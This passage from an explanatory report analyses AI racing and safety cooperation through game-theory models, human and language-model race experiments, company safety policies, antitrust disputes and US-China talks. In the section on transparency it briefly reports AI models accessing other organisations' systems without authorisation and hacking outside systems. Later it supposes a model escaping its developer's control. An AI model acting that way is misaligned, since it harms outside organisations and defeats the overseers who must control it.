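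Gan's model separates the effect of the prize from that of ordinary free-riding. In it, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable:

| How the labs choose | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each for itself, with a prize that favours whoever is ahead | 50% | 75% |
| The same, but each counts the harm its research does to all three labs | 3.1% | 33% |
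| Each for itself, with no advantage from being ahead | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Neither the prize nor the labs' disregard for each other's losses would produce a full-speed race by itself. The prize's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two Gan removes first. That share averages 65 percent across both orders, or 44 percent if the assumed risk at full speed is 25 percent.

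Gan's figures also imply that an agreement creates a strong temptation to cheat. Once all three labs have slowed to the common rule's pace, a lab that secretly finished a month earlier would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, mostly through better odds of winning. The added risk would lower that payoff by less than 0.1 percent.

### When the careless developer suffers too

A free-rider in a public-goods experiment keeps everything they gain, but a developer that cuts corners on safety may ruin itself. This makes cooperation easier, because some safety work is in the developer's own interest. If a careless developer bore all the harm it caused, there would be no public-goods problem.

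Many accidents would fall in between. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did with nuclear power. Each developer then has too little reason to be careful, because its competitors would suffer much of the harm.

A severe enough disaster can change the kind of game the developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers two sides that can either build superintelligent AI or hold off. If the other side holds off, building brings either victory or catastrophe. Holding off is better if:

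**chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > chance of success × gain from winning**

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is above 10 percent, each side prefers to hold off if it is sure that the other will. The game is then a *stag hunt*, and the two sides need a way to reassure each other more than they need penalties. But a side that puts the risk at 5 percent would still build.

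Reassurance may be hard to provide. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that can each stop development for good. If both are rational and see immediately when the other stops, they stop at or before a definite point. They may both continue until disaster strikes if detection is too slow, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

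In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint can be stable, and when it is high, the firms don't race at full speed indefinitely. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In both models, the firms know how dangerous each level of technology is, unlike real developers.

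### People who are not players

In most public-goods experiments, everyone who benefits from a contribution is also a player. An AI disaster could hurt billions of people who have no say in how fast developers work.

Suppose a delay costs $100 million and reduces the expected losses of three developers by $20 million each and those of everyone else by $2 billion in total. The MPCR is 0.2, and the developers together get back only $60 million. They would reject the delay even if they trusted each other completely, although it would benefit the world by more than 20 times its cost.

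Harm to outsiders therefore makes safety harder to provide, and cooperation among developers can't fully solve the problem. Outsiders would need some influence over the decision, for example through regulation or the right to sue. They could also lose if useful products or medical treatments were delayed. Gan's model leaves out both effects, so the rule that is best for the three labs may not be best for society.

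### Leads that last

Players in most experiments start each round afresh, but in a race, progress carries over. A developer that holds back while its rival doesn't will start the next round behind, and it can't catch up just by ceasing to cooperate. Cooperating first is therefore riskier than in the standard game, even if no single round decides the race.

How much riskier the race is depends on how easily other labs can catch up. Under Gan's main assumptions, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. If leads mattered half as much, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

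If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could build a lead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they publish.

### A race model with personal risk

The race experiment closest to this subject is based on a model by The Anh Han and colleagues. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers repeatedly choose whether to develop safely or unsafely, and the unsafe option is cheaper and faster. An unsafe developer may lose everything it has earned, but its loss doesn't hurt the other developers.

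Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, found that such a race is a dilemma only at intermediate levels of risk. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers then reach the prize sooner than two safe ones would, so both benefit from taking risks unless the chance of a setback is above 33 percent. Above 78 percent, developers who copy whatever has worked best for others end up choosing safety without outside pressure. Between those levels, both would do better if both were safe, but copying leads them to take risks.

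Han and colleagues then let developers agree in advance to act safely, with penalties only for those who broke the agreement. In the dilemma range, this reduced unsafe development more than punishment without prior agreements did. When risk was low, it left developers free to work fast. But the model includes only the developers' earnings, so risk-taking that is beneficial in the model could still harm the public.

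### What happens when people race?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants acted as companies in a technological race. In each round, a safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more. Each player earned 1 unit if both moved safely and 2 if both moved unsafely. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

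The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Winners and tied players, but not losers, could then suffer a setback that took away all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had made six unsafe moves in nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk.

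These are a player's expected earnings in units if both players make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, players do much better if both stay safe. But a player can beat an always-safe rival with a single unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent risk and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

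#### The planned comparisons

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe moves 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

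The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and players in it chose unsafe moves 64 percent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in direct comparisons, but not in analyses that accounted for players' backgrounds and the influence of paired players on each other. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others.

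#### Reacting to a rival

The main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 moves by 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This link just missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just moved safely, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe move. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis also included players' first moves, and in a simpler version, the estimate was that players further behind were less likely to switch.

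Matching a rival's unsafe moves resembles conditional cooperation, but players who only wanted the prize would also have had reason to do it, since falling half a step behind could lose them the race. The experimenters also didn't control the rivals' moves, so both players may have been reacting to something earlier in the race.

More importantly, a setback took away only the player's own earnings, so one player's caution didn't protect the other. The experiment therefore tests whether people will race at their own risk, but it can't show whether they would give up a lead to prevent a disaster that hurts everyone.

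Other race experiments with human players are rare. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2002 patent-race experiment by Daniel Zizzo and a 2025 study of AI race simulation games by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. No published experiment seems to have combined a race with a disaster that hits all the players.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race in groups of two to five. The models differed widely in how they responded to rivals, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some could recall the rules but made mistakes tracking the race, so their choices are a poor guide to what people would do.

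### When the risk is shared

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and a catastrophe hurts all the firms, whichever one causes it.

Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put more emphasis on speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects that achieving AGI will leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and try to win.

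Adding players did little to reduce cooperation in public-goods experiments with a fixed MPCR, but in a race each new lab is another rival. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, even though Gan assumes that the number of labs affects the risk only by changing how fast they work.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if one firm could credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals would slow down too, which could leave all of them better off. In a single round of the standard public-goods game, such a commitment would not change how much selfish players contribute.

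Gan's results are less encouraging. Whether rivals slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. Under Gan's main assumptions, they don't respond if one lab slows down slightly. If one lab slowed to the pace set by a rule binding all three, the other two would cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve.

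## How closely do AI firms and states match the laboratory conditions?

Whether rivals respond when one developer slows down depends partly on what they can see, what they can promise each other and who can penalise a cheat. In an experiment, the experimenter settles all of this in advance. AI developers and governments have to arrange it themselves, and by early December 2026 they had done so only in part:

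| What supported cooperation in experiments | Leading AI firms | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Few players who expect to meet again | Present, but other developers are only months behind | Present |
| Seeing what the others contribute | Partly present, through outside evaluators | Mostly missing |
| Talking and making specific promises | Disputed, because of antitrust law | Talks present, specific promises missing |
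| Penalties aimed at free-riders | Mostly missing | Missing, since trade penalties don't depend on safety |
| An outside enforcer | Present, but mostly relies on voluntary measures | Missing |
| Agreement that the danger is real | Disputed | Disputed |

### How many developers matter?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that these three, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. The five developers form a group about the size of a typical laboratory group. Unlike laboratory players, they know who the others are, study each other's products and compete for the same staff.

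An agreement among these five may not be enough, because some developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

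If the leaders stopped improving their models and everyone else kept their present pace, Kimi's developer would catch up in about three months. The leaders would lose their advantage during a six-month pause that excluded that company. The true margin may be wider. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, the leaders have stronger models they haven't released, and followers who learn from the leaders' models might slow down too. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies, so a later agreement can't undo its release.

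The players in Amsterdam often refused to form an organisation that left even one free-rider outside. AI firms may be just as reluctant, and for them an outsider is also a competitor that could overtake them.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In Zurich, each player privately filled in a table showing how much they would contribute if the others gave more or less. Some AI companies publish similar statements of how they would respond to what their competitors do.

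In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its safety policy to stop training a model above a certain level of capability unless the company could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

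| If Anthropic has strong evidence that | It will |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
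| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI's contribution has doubled the pace of AI progress.

None of these commitments requires a delay when the race is close and even one serious competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is when a free-rider does the most harm. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

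Strong evidence about every competitor may also be hard to get. If the chance of getting it is 80 percent for each competitor, and these chances are independent, the chance of getting it for all of them is 41 percent with four competitors (0.8⁴) and 17 percent with eight. The condition covers only competitors close to building such a model, which reduces the number that evidence is needed for.

OpenAI has a clause that works in the opposite direction. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective. In its 2026 *Frontier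 Governance Framework*, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Under this clause, one careless rival is enough to justify an adjustment. Suppose three rivals contribute 15, 15 and 3 tokens. A player who matches their average gives 11, but one who only promises to stay above the lowest could give 4. OpenAI's other conditions make such a large drop less likely, and having to confirm and announce a change gives a rival time to correct a mistake.

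Publishing such rules lets a rival know what its own restraint would achieve, an advantage that laboratory players lacked because they never saw each other's tables. But a company can rewrite its rule, as Anthropic did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Conditional cooperators give less when they expect less of others, so a broken promise can do harm even if the original promise was unwise.

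#### Going first

Anthropic has since restricted itself without waiting for others. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This costs it sales, but a company that pauses releases can still train models and use them internally, so its rivals can't easily tell how much it has given up.

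Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that competitors will copy good safety practices out of self-interest, because those practices attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His main evidence is his own experience of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice.

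In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, a contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each token given. If each token given also brought in talent or business worth 0.3 tokens, the loss would be halved, and at 0.6 the dilemma would disappear. The mechanism is therefore plausible for inexpensive safeguards that recruits and customers can see, but it would have to be much stronger to offset the losses from a long delay.

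Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees this as a reason not to trust Anthropic with the decision, since it is calling for restraint while winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the collective-risk game, groups succeeded more often when rich players gave early, but those players, unlike Anthropic, had no product to sell.

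### What outsiders can see inside a company

Laboratory players usually saw each other's exact contributions after every round. AI companies have begun to offer a rough substitute. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced in October that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

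In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now works inside two of the three leading companies, so it could in principle judge both by the same standard.

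Such reports are still much harder to compare than the tokens in an experiment. Anthropic warns in its policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Two companies could each believe they were contributing more than the other and cut back to match.

Delay is another difference. Suppose that all players use grim trigger, but need *d* rounds to find out that someone has cheated. The cheat collects the temptation payoff in each of those rounds, so the earlier condition for cooperation becomes:

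**pᵈ ≥ (temptation − cooperation) ÷ (temptation − no cooperation)**

Here *p* is again the continuation probability. In the four-player game, the right-hand side is 0.5, which gives these thresholds:

| Rounds before the others find out | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

With monthly rounds and a continuation probability of 0.9, selfish firms could keep cooperating if cheating was discovered within six months, but not if it took seven. An evaluator who works inside a company can therefore do more to sustain cooperation than an equally accurate one who reviews it once a year.

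Companies reveal some problems themselves. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Outsiders may learn of other problems much later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

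### Talking without breaking the law

Experimenters could tell players they were free to talk, but AI companies in the United States have to consider whether discussing a slowdown would break antitrust law.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days later, four people who pay for these companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to hold back progress, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

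The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They cite a July statement as evidence that coordination began earlier. In it, senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies do not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has ruled out giving such powerful companies any exemption because they could use it to collude.

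Outside experts mostly prefer something between a formal antitrust exemption and no guidance at all. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

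The dispute matters because vague promises are legally safer but less useful. Groups in the laboratory did best when they agreed on specific amounts, because these made cheating easy to notice. A promise that each company will wait three months before its next release is just as easy to check, but it looks like the output limits cartels set. A general statement in favour of safety carries less legal risk, but a company could do almost anything without contradicting it.

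Some forms of coordination avoid much of this difficulty. Companies can agree on how to test models without agreeing on when to release them, and the signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. A government could set one minimum for everyone, which would resemble the uniform commitment that worked best in the negotiation experiment. Buyers would still need protection when companies meet, because sellers in oligopoly experiments used similar conversations to raise prices.

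### Who can penalise a careless developer?

A laboratory player could spend one token to take three from a free-rider, but a company has no such power over its rivals. It can criticise them publicly, hire away their staff, lobby for stricter rules, or sue if they have harmed it. These measures are slow, and the target knows who is behind them, so it can retaliate. If several companies together refused to deal with a careless one, that could raise antitrust problems.

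Nvidia could in principle do more, since many developers depend on its chips. But it earns money by selling them, and *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the calls to slow down.

Governments can impose central sanctions, but the US government has mostly relied on consent:

- In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*).
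- In August, officials briefed companies on a framework for reviewing models before release. Taking part is optional, and the White House did not plan to publish the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).
- Under the September accord, developers should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Donald Trump called it morally binding.

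Secrecy limits how far the August framework can support cooperation. The companies that officials briefed know the standard, but the public and any developer they didn't brief don't know it and can't judge how much passing a review means.

The government has also used much heavier measures. Parekh writes that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. If breaking a known safety rule reliably led to a penalty that severe, the penalty could outweigh a large gain from cheating. An unpredictable penalty gives a company less reason to be careful, because being careful may not protect it. The players who faced profit-seeking punishers in Alam and Rai's experiments had a similar problem.

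Binding rules exist elsewhere. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Amodei wants federal legislation to go further, with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Huamani reports that Trump has rejected calls for new regulation.

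### Two governments that keep meeting

The United States and China match the experiments with pairs more closely than the firms do. Each knows who the other is, and neither can leave the game. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, held a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 and planned to meet a third and fourth time that year, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

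At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about the technology's risks and benefits by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the agreement in almost the same words. But in mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

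The incident channel could help with accidents, since laboratory players were more patient with a defection when they knew it might not have been deliberate. A quick warning that a model has escaped its developer's control might stop the other side from treating the incident as an attack. But the other side would have to believe the warning, and a government that did intend an attack could send the same one.

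The channel doesn't require either country to limit anything. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither position is a promise the other side could check.

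The US and Chinese governments also seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has insisted that it must remain under human control. Public statements may not reveal what either government privately believes. But if one side thinks there is little risk, the threat of a shared disaster gives it little reason to hold back.

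### Export controls as punishment

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. Like punishment in the laboratory, this leaves both sides worse off, since American companies lose sales and Chinese developers lose computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen the two countries still disagreed about chips and export controls.

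The chip controls give China no direct reason to make its models safer, because it would not escape the controls by doing so. Laboratory punishment raised contributions because players could avoid it by contributing. If a player in the four-player game instead lost 10 tokens whatever they did, they would earn 22 by contributing along with everyone else and 34 by free-riding while the others contributed, so free-riding would still earn 12 more.

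The controls might help in a different way, by widening the American lead so that US companies can slow down for longer before a Chinese rival catches up. Amodei favours keeping the controls while the United States negotiates with China on safety. But the more the controls hold China back, the less reason it has to accept limits that would preserve its disadvantage. Offering to relax the controls in return for verified safety measures would give China a reason to accept, but would also give up some of the American lead.

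Economic penalties can also provoke retaliation. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, after the United States raised tariffs in 2025. The restrictions reduced supplies to other countries as well as the United States. After more than a year of conflict, officials at the September summit were still working to return shipments to appropriate levels, and the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

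That retaliation was a response to tariffs, not chip controls, but it shows that each country can hurt the other. In Nikiforakis's experiment, students who could strike back at their punishers earned less than those who could not punish at all. States that expect retaliation may punish less, or they may enter a series of reprisals that harms both, with no court or government that has the authority over them to end it.

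### What one country can check about another

Large data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders can estimate how much computing power they contain. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that one of the largest sites in China had about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Such an estimate doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same data centre could be training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or testing safeguards. Inspectors would probably need access to the site, its records or the chips themselves to tell these apart. The September summit created a way to report incidents but no system of inspections.

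Even good inspections could cause unnecessary conflict if violations were rare. Suppose inspectors catch 90 percent of violations but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the months without a violation. If the other country cheats in 5 percent of months, then over 100 months inspectors will raise about 4.5 genuine alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two thirds of alarms will be false.

If a second, independent inspection gave the same result, the chance that the violation was real would rise from 32 to 81 percent. Checking twice before retaliating therefore avoids most mistakes. But it also gives a cheater more time before retaliation, so cooperation requires a higher continuation probability.

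Unequal capacity makes it harder to agree on a rule. If one country has 100 units of computing power and another has 20, a limit of 50 units each would constrain only the first. Cutting both by half would leave them with 50 and 10, preserving the first country's five-to-one advantage. Each country can argue that the rule that favors it is fair. Rich and poor players in the collective-risk experiments faced a similar disagreement, but they at least knew exactly how much everyone had.

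### A first step on autonomous weapons

States have made some progress on the narrower problem of autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, but that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

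The decision shows that rival powers can agree to negotiate about military AI. So far it provides for talks, but no specific promises or penalties. It also concerns how states use AI in weapons, not how companies train more capable models. The best open-weight model is only three months behind the leaders, so a similar two-year process for advanced AI might produce its first draft several generations of models too late.

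### Do small numbers outweigh secrecy and high stakes?

Other conditions besides the number of players support the optimistic case. The leading companies will keep competing for years, they have the resources to study their incentives, and a disaster would hurt them too. Within a day of Amodei's call to slow down, three of his rivals endorsed it. The July statement suggests that many senior employees see competitive pressure as an obstacle to slowing down. If some companies keep racing only because they underestimate the others' willingness to slow down, better evidence about each other could change what they do, as it would for conditional cooperators.

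Endorsing restraint requires little of the companies, however, and they have much to gain from moving ahead while others wait. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of catastrophic risks. But OpenAI's Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could make confident safety decisions, so companies can resist pressure from investors.

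Secrecy and high stakes together also make cooperation harder than either does alone. In the four-player game, raising the temptation payoff from 44 to 80 tokens increases the required continuation probability from 0.50 to 0.80 if the others notice cheating after one round. If they need six rounds to notice, the same raise increases it from 0.89 to 0.96. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if players expect about 26 more rounds, instead of 8. Companies that think one advance could soon decide the race will not expect that many.

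The same calculation suggests that, under present conditions, companies are most likely to cooperate on sharing test methods, reporting incidents and admitting evaluators. These steps barely reduce a company's lead, so it gains little by cheating, and the small number of companies and their repeated contact may be enough to sustain cooperation. A company could gain much more by breaking an agreement to delay a more capable model, its rivals might not find out for months, and a US court may yet rule the agreement illegal.
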